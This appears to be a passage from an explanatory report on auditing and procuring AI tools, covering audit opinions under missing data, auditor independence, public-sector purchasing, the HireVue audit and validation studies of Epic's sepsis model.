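The vendor in the hiring example could assess itself, since *EU AI Act conformity assessment* lists employment among the areas with no third party involved. In the procedure described in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the vendor checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that it developed the system as documented. The resulting declaration is the vendor's statement about its own product, so a buyer shouldn't mistake it for an outside audit.

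A notified body also examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. Its advantage is that it can demand the training and test data and run further tests. The Commission can extend this kind of assessment to employment and the other self-assessed areas, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

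Many existing tools will not be subject to the new duties for some time. Under the European Union's amended rules, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Criteria, evidence, test and opinion

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adapts the methods of financial auditing to produce a clearer result than a certificate does. It calls this a criterion audit. Everyone who wrote it works for BABL AI, a company that has used the method for New York bias audits since 2022. An audit of this kind has four main parts:

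1. The auditor turns a law or standard into criteria that evidence can show to be met or unmet. The New York criteria include naming someone responsible for the risk of disparate impact, defining that person's duties, and proving that the person carried them out.
2. The auditee submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor can ask for more documents or interview staff.
3. The auditor tests whether the evidence is true, for example by reading communication logs.
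4. The auditor publishes a finding on each criterion and a formal opinion on the whole.

The auditor can test the system directly instead of reviewing the auditee's tests. According to the framework, direct testing is a better safeguard against rubber-stamping, though reviewing existing tests is more efficient when a company has dozens of systems.

A criterion audit can only be as demanding as its criteria. The New York criterion on impact ratios requires only disclosure, as does the law. Another criterion requires auditors to calculate statistical significance according to the federal guidelines that the EEOC is withdrawing, so they may soon need different guidelines.

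### Choosing an opinion when records are missing

Financial auditors distinguish two levels of assurance, which are separate from the levels Brundage and colleagues propose for the most capable AI models. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and states the conclusion positively, as in "In our opinion, the tool met the criteria." An auditor giving limited assurance does less work, mostly asking questions and looking for inconsistent figures, and reports only that nothing they found suggests the tool failed to meet the criteria.

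Limited assurance, in which the auditor reports that nothing came to light to suggest a problem, is a poor choice when ground truth is missing. An auditor with no outcomes for rejected applicants is unlikely to find evidence that the tool rejected good ones, so the same report would be true of a good tool or a terrible one.

Financial auditors have four types of opinion. A clean opinion means that the statement under audit is fair in all important respects. A qualified opinion means that it is fair except for a particular problem or a part that the auditor couldn't check. An adverse opinion means that it is wrong in ways that affect the whole. A disclaimer means that the auditor refuses to give an opinion because they couldn't get enough evidence and the gap could affect the whole.

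AI auditing has no agreed set of standard conclusions, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* acknowledges. The EU's rules for auditing large online platforms specify three (positive, positive with comments, and negative), while New York's hiring law doesn't require auditors to state a conclusion.

But auditors could apply the four opinions to AI by comparing the claim with the bounds on the missing data. The table does this for claims about the 1,000 applicants, counting people as qualified if an interviewer judged them to be.

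| Claim | What the evidence allows | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The tool advanced at least 35% of qualified applicants | 38% to 100%, without interviewing anyone it rejected | Clean |
| At least 65% of those it advanced were qualified, and recall was within 5 points across groups | The first figure is 70%, but there are too few interviews to check the second | Qualified, or a refusal if the second part is what matters to readers |
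| The tool advanced at least 80% of qualified applicants | 59% to 78%, after interviewing a random 54 of those it rejected | Adverse |
| Neither group's impact ratio was below 0.8 | Group B's rate was between 0.53 and 1.35 times group A's | Refusal |

Auditors can give a clean opinion despite missing records if the claim would hold whatever those records contained. They can also give an adverse opinion, as with the claim of 80% recall, which fails even though nobody knows whether the other 480 rejected applicants were qualified.

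A qualified opinion is appropriate when the missing records affect one separable part of the claim and the rest is still useful without it. Vendors usually prefer this to a refusal, so the auditor should consider what readers want to know. If an employer is buying the tool because the vendor promises equal recall, a report that approves everything except equal recall is misleading.

When the threshold lies between the bounds and the claim is central, the auditor should decline to give an opinion. The auditor can still report the bounds and list the records that would narrow them. The auditor shouldn't issue a pass by assuming that the 200 applicants with no group on file resemble the other 800. That assumption may be reasonable, but a vendor could quote the pass without mentioning it.

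### What the report should contain

Whatever the opinion, readers need enough detail to tell what it covers. The report should state:

1. The version of the system, its settings, and any updates during the period.
2. The dates that the data cover, and the dates of the auditor's own tests.
3. Where the data came from, who chose the records, and how the auditor checked them.
4. The share of records missing for each measurement. In the hiring example, 20% of applicants have no group on file, and 48% have no interview result even after the extra 54 interviews.
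5. Each assumption, and how the result would change if it were wrong.
6. Uses that the auditor didn't test, such as other jobs, other cut-off scores or other employers' applicants.
7. Who paid for the audit, and any other business between the auditor and that organisation.
8. Who saw the draft, what they had the right to change, and what they removed.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* would let the auditee review a draft only for factual errors and for omissions that materially affected the report. An auditee may also influence an audit by controlling its scope. The German Marshall Fund reports that human rights groups accused Facebook's executives of delaying and narrowing an assessment of the company's impact in India. If the auditee can redact findings, the auditor should say whether the redactions affect the conclusions, as METR did after the Hugging Face investigation.

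The same details help to keep the auditor's own wording accurate. A vendor might want to print this sentence in a brochure:

> An independent audit confirmed that our hiring tool passes the four-fifths rule and is free of bias.

The auditor could defend this one instead:

> Among the 800 applicants whose group the employer had on file, version 4 advanced group B at 0.84 times group A's rate. The employer had no group on file for another 200 applicants, so the ratio for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.35.

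The new sentence is longer and much less useful for marketing the tool. It omits "free of bias" because an impact ratio can't establish that, and "independent" because readers can better judge the auditor's independence from a statement of who paid for the audit.

### Paying and supervising auditors

A vendor that chooses its own auditor can look for one who is likely to approve the product, a practice known in finance as opinion shopping. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* warns that little prevents AI auditors from making their audits as easy as possible to pass, and that a firm with stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose business. It still accepts payment by the auditee if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. That position benefits BABL AI, an AI auditor, though the warning about easy audits reflects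 poorly on its industry.

Auditors can still criticize a company that pays them. In 2018 Facebook commissioned an audit of its record on civil rights, and in 2020 the auditors called some of its decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". But the company said it wouldn't make every change they asked for, and the German Marshall Fund points out that nobody could force it to.

Possible safeguards include banning auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit and making auditors legally liable for false assurance. Having a public body choose the auditor would deal with opinion shopping more directly, even if the company still paid for the audit.

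Supervising the auditors is another safeguard. In the US, a public oversight board created after the Enron scandal inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies. AI auditing has no established equivalent, although California's new laws provide for a register of auditors.

*Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, considered how to improve AI auditing. It found that the quality of AI assurance services was unclear, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation certified competence in AI assurance. It compared three remedies: certifying or registering individual auditors, certifying particular audit methods, and accrediting audit firms. It preferred to start with individuals. Technical standards for AI are still developing, so certifying a method now could suggest that experts agree on it when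 they don't.

The government has since set up a consortium, initially for one year, to develop the profession. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* says the consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and work out what information auditors need from the companies they audit. Because the code is voluntary, vendors will still be able to hire auditors who ignore it.

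Industry is also closely involved. The trade association techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group, according to its announcement, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*. Another member, the standards organisation BSI, sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets. Such members know the work but have a financial interest in how demanding the rules become.

Manheim and colleagues argue that industry-led standards and audits lack credibility and undermine other efforts. They also argue that fixed standards become outdated too quickly, since the model behind a product such as ChatGPT, and the ways people use it, can change within a year. They propose an independent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising its standards and involve the public as well as developers, auditors and governments. They cite independent bodies in accounting, aviation, nuclear power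 and medicine as precedents.

Formal independence wouldn't be enough, because companies can gain influence over public bodies too. Manheim and colleagues themselves mention this risk in the regulation of medicines. A board would also need expertise from the industry it was meant to be independent of. But it could set how much missing data should force auditors to refuse an opinion, a rule that auditors competing for clients have little reason to adopt themselves. Without such a rule, a vendor whose auditor refuses because 200 applicants have no recorded group can hire another who leaves them out and reports a ratio of 0.84.

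## How buyers use audit reports for off-the-shelf AI

The employer in the hiring example bought its screening tool ready-made, so it has to judge the tool partly from what the vendor sends. An audit report can affect that judgment only if the employer gets it in time and reads it.

### Where audit evidence enters a purchase

Organisations buy AI in different ways, but a formal purchase usually includes most of these stages:

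1. Market search. The buyer looks at what is for sale, mostly through websites and sales demonstrations. At this stage it is likelier to see a sentence quoted from an audit than the audit itself.
2. Tender. The buyer publishes its requirements and vendors send proposals. The buyer can ask for the full audit report and award points for it.
3. Vendor questionnaire. The buyer asks standard questions about training data, test results and independent evaluations.
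4. Security review. IT staff check that the product protects data and works with existing systems. Vendors often send SOC 2 reports or ISO certificates for this.
5. Contract. The buyer can demand future audits, a right to run its own tests and notice of updates.
6. Renewal. The buyer can ask for an audit of the current version and compare it with its own experience.

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities about how their cities buy AI. In one city, a panel of ten scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then invited the top three vendors to give demonstrations. Under such a system, an audit report can raise a vendor's score only if one of the criteria covers it.

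In many of the cities, the IT review was the only check that applied to AI. Reviewers looked at security, ease of set-up and compatibility. They didn't usually ask whether the system worked, because buyers of ordinary software tend to assume its makers programmed it correctly.

Cities had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled system. Several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to once problems appeared. One city struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed it five support calls.

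By the time a contract comes up for renewal, the buyer has used the product but may not have recorded what it learned. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, gives an example from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Officials found that a model for spotting disaster damage in aerial images did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record, and FEMA continued using that vendor for another 12 months. FEMA has since retired the system.

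### Purchases that skip these stages

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities get most of their AI without a formal tender. Employees can use a government purchasing card for anything below a set price, including many subscriptions. They can also sign up for free tools, accept donated ones, or "piggyback" on a contract another government negotiated. Vendors also add AI features to software a city already has. All these routes are easy to use, though the conclusion rests on interviews rather than a count of purchases.

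In the best-known case, Palantir gave the New Orleans police its predictive policing software free of charge, so the deal never triggered the usual checks, including a debate and vote by the city council. The public found out about the partnership in 2018 (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025, *Want Accountable AI in Government?*). Key officials and council members hadn't known about it either.

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free and cheap tools. This review works best where all software must pass through one online system. Elsewhere, reviewers may not hear about a tool until a department has bought it, and some reviewers cannot stop a purchase.

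### What city staff could find out

Buyers often had difficulty getting answers from vendors, who cited intellectual property when they refused to share training data or break down accuracy by demographic group. One IT director whose city required an AI review turned down a product because the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". Other cities bought products from vendors that hadn't met the cities' standards.

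Staff who did get figures often couldn't interpret them. A privacy specialist described asking vendors for a standard measure of how well a model fits its data, then not knowing whether the answer was good. Vendors tested their products on their own private datasets, so staff couldn't compare products either. Many wanted someone else to vet the systems, for example through third-party certification.

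Johnson and colleagues found the cities through their own contacts and didn't interview vendors, and their sample leans towards large cities. Smaller cities are probably worse off, since employees in those they reached were less likely to know what help was available.

### Fact sheets that vendors fill in themselves

The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, has tried to make vendors' answers more consistent. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, data, testing and oversight. Vendors have to complete a FactSheet to join the coalition, which publishes many of the completed FactSheets in a searchable register.

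In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored each sheet from 1 to 3 with a rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology. Sheets did best on the product's purpose and limits, where 16 of the 39 got full marks. On training data and on evaluation, 22 got the lowest score, meaning they contained little or no relevant information.

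One vendor wrote that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods". Another wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" but did not say what they showed. Ten sheets listed the type of data, such as old permit applications, but few of them identified the towns it came from.

Of the 39 sheets, 21 gave no performance results. Eighteen of those mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no number. Sheets with a number often omitted what the vendor had tested the product on, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public dataset. Some answered the question about performance with time saved, which matters to a buyer but doesn't show how often the product is wrong.

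Evasion explains only part of this. Vendors feared that competitors would use public records laws to get their answers. Many had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data had gone into it. But some vendors said they saw the sheet as a chance to stand out.

With little information available, public bodies often treated SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a sign of general quality. This is understandable, because no comparable certificate exists for a model's behaviour or bias. But a vendor with good security and a poor model can then look better than one with a good model and no certificate.

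Kuehnert and colleagues are more positive about the sheets for starting a conversation. A vague answer gives the buyer something specific to ask about. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the buyer can ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the model. One official said a vendor had answered frankly, if imperfectly, because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it.

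The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence about missing results. It comes from interviews with people who use the sheets, and the researchers partnered with the coalition's leaders. They didn't measure whether the conversations led to better information or better purchases. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on these sheets alone, and suggest that governments combine the sheets with independent audits, pilots or tests.

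### Federal purchases

Buyers with more money have these problems too. GAO studied 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. It read 44 contracts and agreements and also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce. All five agencies reported the same six obstacles.

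| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| Too few technical experts | VA staff struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor to help process benefit claims |
| Rights over data and intellectual property | FEMA couldn't share its damage model's results with state partners |
| Slow purchasing | VA leaders said some contracts take two years to award |
| Vague requirements and contract terms | Managers of Maven, a Defense Department project that finds possible targets in images, couldn't hold early vendors to weekly deliverables |
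| Testing before and after purchase | Government standards experts said that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't yet exist |
| Unclear prices | The Army rejected a licence that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year |

These obstacles can compound each other. FEMA needed a tool quickly to help local communities plan for disasters, so it used an existing contract. That contract limited the terms FEMA could add, and the agency couldn't make the vendor test the tool after the purchase.

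Federal guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to test products before awarding a contract and to keep their test data away from the vendor. Maven's managers gave small contracts to several vendors and tried their products before committing to a larger purchase. Chile's digital agency checks vendors' claims in a "sandbox" before full deployment, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*.

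GAO recommended that Defense, Homeland Security, VA and GSA each require their officials to record what they learn from AI purchases, including which contract clauses work, and share it through a central collection run by GSA. All four agreed. VA, for example, had dropped a tool for detecting suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers because the benefit didn't justify the cost. It didn't document the lessons, even though it was buying other AI for suicide prevention.

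Shared records would help agencies write better contracts, but they can't replace tests that nobody has run. GAO chose its 13 cases for variety, so they don't show how common each problem is. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA has since issued AI purchasing rules that it can use immediately, before formal rulemaking.

### Hospitals as buyers

Evidence on private buyers is thinner, and the best of it concerns American hospitals, many of which are private. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used AI to make predictions, such as which patients were likely to get worse, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that four in five of these hospitals got some of their models from the company that supplied their patient records system, and that 82% checked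 models for accuracy and 74% for bias. But ASTP found that fewer hospitals checked all or most of their models.

The figures are lower for tests on a hospital's own patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes research in which 61% of hospitals with predictive models had used their own data to check accuracy, and 44% had used it to check for bias. MedTech Dive reports that hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to run such tests. This may be because hospitals that buy a finished model assume somebody else has tested it, or because hospitals that can build models are the ones with staff who can test them.

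### The HireVue audit

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. In 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by Cathy O'Neil, who defends black box auditing.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) summarises in eight pages its audit of HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software scored candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. In the case ORCAA examined, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. ORCAA read HireVue's documents and asked its staff, a customer, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neurodivergent candidates what could go wrong. It then worked with HireVue to rank their concerns and plan how to address them.

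This process led to at least one improvement. HireVue's software was setting aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, which minority candidates gave more often, were a main cause. HireVue started scoring those answers automatically, which closed the gap in who got a human reviewer, but not necessarily any gap in scores.

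ORCAA concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also stated that this was "not a comprehensive audit", that the case wasn't necessarily representative of HireVue's business, and that it had relied on the company's statements about which fixes were complete. The audit left out assessments built for individual clients. ORCAA checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or standard tests would have given, but not whether high scorers did well in the job. The report describes HireVue's rules for withholding a biased model but contains no selection rates or impact ratios for any assessment.

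HireVue (2021) announced the result in a press release that quoted the "work as advertised" line and called the audited product "a representative use case". Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a legal agreement first, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that ORCAA audited HireVue without analysing the company's data or testing its models, and accuses HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. Ryan Carrier, who runs an organisation that certifies AI auditors, called reports like ORCAA's "a consulting gig" in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022).

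HireVue denied restricting ORCAA. Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, told HR Brew that the company provided every analysis the auditors asked for and explained its algorithms in detail. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Zuloaga said that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case and was mainly interested in how the system affected people. The company added that its press release had specified the audit's scope, and its chief executive denied misrepresenting anything. O'Neil said she couldn't comment, so the public has only HireVue's account of the access it gave.

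Even if that account is entirely accurate, it doesn't answer the main objection. A buyer needs to know what the auditor tested, and an auditor with unlimited access to data may still not analyse it. The press release did name the product, as HireVue says, but it also used the word "representative", which went beyond what ORCAA was willing to write. Zuloaga explained the word by saying that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take.

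Brookings contrasts this with the audit of Pymetrics, another hiring vendor, by researchers at Northeastern University. They examined source code, data and seven models, some of them picked at random, without telling the company beforehand what they would look at. They were paid before the results were in. But they published no bias figures for the finished models, and they didn't test whether the product picked good workers. Christo Wilson, who led the team, told HR Brew that he didn't feel fully qualified to test that.

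HireVue still commissions audits and describes them as routine in its *AI Explainability Statement* (2025). Since January 2023, these have included audits under New York City's hiring law, though pooled data can make the results hard to apply to any one employer.

### Whether vendor-commissioned audits help buyers

The argument for these audits is that buyers would otherwise have even less information. ORCAA's report had no impact ratios, but it identified the products the audit left out and disclosed that HireVue hadn't finished studying the effect of accents on scores. Few of the fact sheets disclosed such limitations. Brookings accepts that the audit created slightly more transparency than a private review would have, and may have improved the product. Vendors also take a risk when they commission an audit. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because lawyers fear what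 will happen if she finds a problem the company can't fix.

But that fear also gives vendors a reason to commission audits only of products they expect to pass, so published audits may make the market look better than it is. Auditors also have a financial interest because they need clients. Brookings notes that the more thorough of the two hiring audits came from academics who had other income. Two audits are too few to show that this income explains the difference, particularly since the academics were also paid for their audit.

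The greater danger arises when vendors summarise the findings. Harver's summary of an audit of Pymetrics' assessments by the firm BABL AI appears on the website of the bank Standard Chartered. In it, Harver describes the tools to candidates as "fair and unbiased", based on comparisons by sex, race and the two combined. But an audit can meet New York's requirements whatever the results of those comparisons.

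A limited audit is therefore useful to a buyer who reads the whole report but may mislead one who sees only the vendor's summary. The city employees who couldn't interpret a vendor's accuracy figures are the most likely to rely on the summary, and also most need outside help. They could at least require the full report in the tender and give no points for a press release or certificate in its place. If a vendor will show the report only under a confidentiality agreement, the buyer should make sure the agreement lets it share the report with an outside expert.

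## Checking whether a vendor's audit holds for the buyer's own use

A buyer with the full audit report still has to work out whether its results apply to the product on offer and the people the buyer would use it on. Suppose a hotel chain is considering the hiring tool, and the vendor sends the chain the audit report on the original employer's 1,000 applicants.

### Comparing the audited system with the one on offer

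The hotel chain should write down what it wants the tool to do before looking at the vendor's results. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* recommends this because buyers often evaluate a capable product before deciding what they need it for. The chain can then compare its plans with the audit item by item.

| What differs | Results that no longer apply | Results that still carry some weight |
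|---|---|---|
| Version: the vendor has retrained or replaced the model | Every figure measured on the old model | None, until someone shows that old applications still get the same scores |
| Cut-off score | Selection rates, impact ratios, precision and recall | The AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank people across all cut-offs |
| Population | Figures for kinds of people the audit left out, and precision if qualified people are rarer or more common | Recall, if the applicants and jobs are similar |
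| Language | All accuracy and fairness figures, if every audited application was in another language | Findings about security and record-keeping |
| Date | None, if nothing else has changed | All figures, but less so as applicants and jobs change |
| Human step | Figures for final decisions | Figures for the tool's own scores |

The product's name alone doesn't establish the version. TAIRC points out that a reseller may add filters to a language model, an integrator may add search or ranking software, and the buyer may add its own instructions and documents. A change to any of these can invalidate earlier tests even if the name stays the same.

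A different cut-off is easier to handle than a different model, because an auditor who kept the scores can recalculate the selection rates. Precision is harder to recalculate if the new cut-off is lower, because few of the additional people the tool would advance were interviewed.

A mention of "a human in the loop" in the vendor's brochure isn't enough, so the chain should ask what its recruiters would see and whether they would have the time and authority to disagree with the tool.

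### How common true cases are

Even if the tool works equally well in both places, its alerts may be right much less often in one of them. Suppose a tool catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| | 30% are true cases | 3% are true cases |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 300 | 30 |
| True cases flagged | 240 | 24 |
| Other cases wrongly flagged | 70 | 97 |
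| Share of alerts that are right | 77% | 20% |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 87% | 90% |

In general, if a share *π* of cases are true, the tool catches a share *s* of them and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Overall accuracy is slightly higher in the right-hand column because there are many negative cases and the tool correctly leaves most of them unflagged. A vendor could therefore advertise 90% accuracy for a tool even though four out of five of its alerts are wrong.

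At the original employer, the hiring tool's precision (the share of advanced applicants who were qualified) was 70%. The tool advanced an estimated 67% of qualified applicants and 27% of unqualified ones. If those two rates stay the same at the hotel chain but only 10% of its applicants are qualified, precision would fall to about 22%.

The two rates may differ from one buyer to the next, though, because they depend on how hard each buyer's cases are to tell apart.

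### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model to predict sepsis. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

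Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, where 0.5 is chance. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan and got 0.63, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Just 12% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

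According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the model would probably have caught 183 patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time and whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is a benefit, but staff would have had to handle alerts on about 38 hospital stays for each of these patients.

Singh attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to how each side defined sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated each case's onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said this definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients, but didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong.

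The timing of the predictions matters just as much. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied the same model at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after clinicians had ordered tests or treatment for sepsis, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Clinicians placed such orders before the patient met the definition in 85% of cases, so the model may have been picking up what they already suspected. The 0.47 is the most relevant figure for a hospital that wants early warnings.

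The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. In a study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis and cancer were more common.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. It also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 visits to four health systems, each of which had retrained it. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

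| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Other patients wrongly flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

This time the developer's claim held up. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one in all four systems. But a hospital couldn't have used that figure to decide where to set its alerts. If Michigan had set its alerts at Emory's score of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Michigan's alerts were right about half as often as Emory's, because the model wrongly flagged nearly three times the share of patients without sepsis. This happened even though sepsis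 was slightly more common at Michigan, which by itself should have made its alerts more reliable.

The 60% figure also leaves some patients out. The model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there. The definition of sepsis also covers only patients who eventually got antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so the figures don't include cases that both the model and the staff missed.

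*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at three Boston-area hospitals without retraining it. Judged by each patient's highest score, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave 6 false alerts for every true one. Judged prediction by prediction, which is closer to what staff experience, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and gave 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after one goes off. When the researchers simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

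Other researchers found figures higher than 0.62 for individual predictions, perhaps because they calculated them differently and tested retrained models. Even so, a hospital that plans to mute alerts needs results measured with the muting in place.

Hospitals also have to check which version a result describes. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version, while more than 100 still used the original.

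### Running a local trial

A buyer can avoid many of these problems by running the tool silently alongside its current practice, so that the tool scores real cases but staff don't see the scores. Hiding the scores also keeps them from influencing the outcome data. If clinicians see an alert and order a culture and antibiotics because of it, those orders can cause the patient to be recorded as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct.

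Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. They retrained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on patients from early 2023, then ran it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. They calculated the minimum sample size and set out how they would choose alert thresholds. They also read 35 patient records to check that their code identified sepsis correctly.

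The results were close to Epic's own, with an AUROC of 0.89 on the definition Epic had used for training, and 0.85 and 0.94 on two other common definitions. At thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alarms, between 6% and 11% of alerts were correct, depending on the definition. A hospital that hadn't picked a definition beforehand could have chosen whichever made the tool look best.

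The hotel chain should likewise choose its measure of success before anyone sees a score. It might require the tool to advance at least 80% of the applicants its interviewers judge qualified, without advancing more people than its recruiters interview now. It should calculate the same percentage for its recruiters, because a tool that falls short of 80% may still outperform them.

The sample size depends on the number of true cases. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *m*, the buyer needs about

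$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

If the chain expects recall of around 80% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, it needs 246 qualified applicants. That means about 820 applicants if 30% are qualified and 8,200 if 3% are, assuming the chain learns every applicant's outcome. To measure recall this precisely in each of two groups, it needs 246 qualified applicants from each.

A hospital eventually learns how most of its patients fared, whatever the model predicted, but an employer has to interview applicants to find out whether they are qualified. Suppose the chain's recruiters interview 300 of 1,000 applicants as usual, and the tool would have rejected 120 of those 300. If 50 of the 120 turn out to be qualified, the chain knows that the tool would have rejected at least 50 qualified applicants. The chain should also interview a random sample of the 700 whom the recruiters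 turned down. Otherwise the comparison leaves out qualified applicants whom the recruiters missed but the tool would have selected.

A silent trial can't show whether staff would make better decisions with the tool. Dutta and colleagues note that researchers have published thousands of sepsis models but shown a clinical benefit from relatively few. They found only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes. It compared patients before and after alerts began and found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis afterward. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, so the improvement may partly reflect staff recording milder cases as sepsis. If the tool passes the silent trial, the hotel chain could switch it on at a random half of its hotels and compare the two halves.

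### Contract terms that supply missing records

A trial covers one version over a few months. To keep checking the tool after that, the buyer needs rights that it can usually get only before it signs:

1. Logs of every case, with the version, input, score, cut-off and final decision.
2. Access for an auditor whom the buyer chooses, including permission to submit test cases.
3. Notice before the vendor changes the model, its instructions, its filters or its data sources, with enough time to repeat the trial.
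4. Return of all scores and outcome data in a usable format, during the contract and when it ends.
5. A right to stop using the tool, or go back to the previous version, if it misses the agreed measure.

Several public bodies have published wording or guidance that buyers can adapt.

| Text | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025) | Access for independent evaluation, regular monitoring, notice of new AI features, and a return to the old version if a new one does badly | Current guidance for federal agencies, but not for states or companies |
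| California Department of Technology's *GenAI Special Provisions* (2025) | The vendor tracks the accuracy and bias of the output and shares both the measurements and the output itself | Model terms for state contracts |
| GovAI Coalition standard clauses | Sections on performance, bias, notice, monitoring and auditing, to add to an existing contract | Template |
| European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) | Terms for public bodies that buy high-risk AI | Working document, not an official position |

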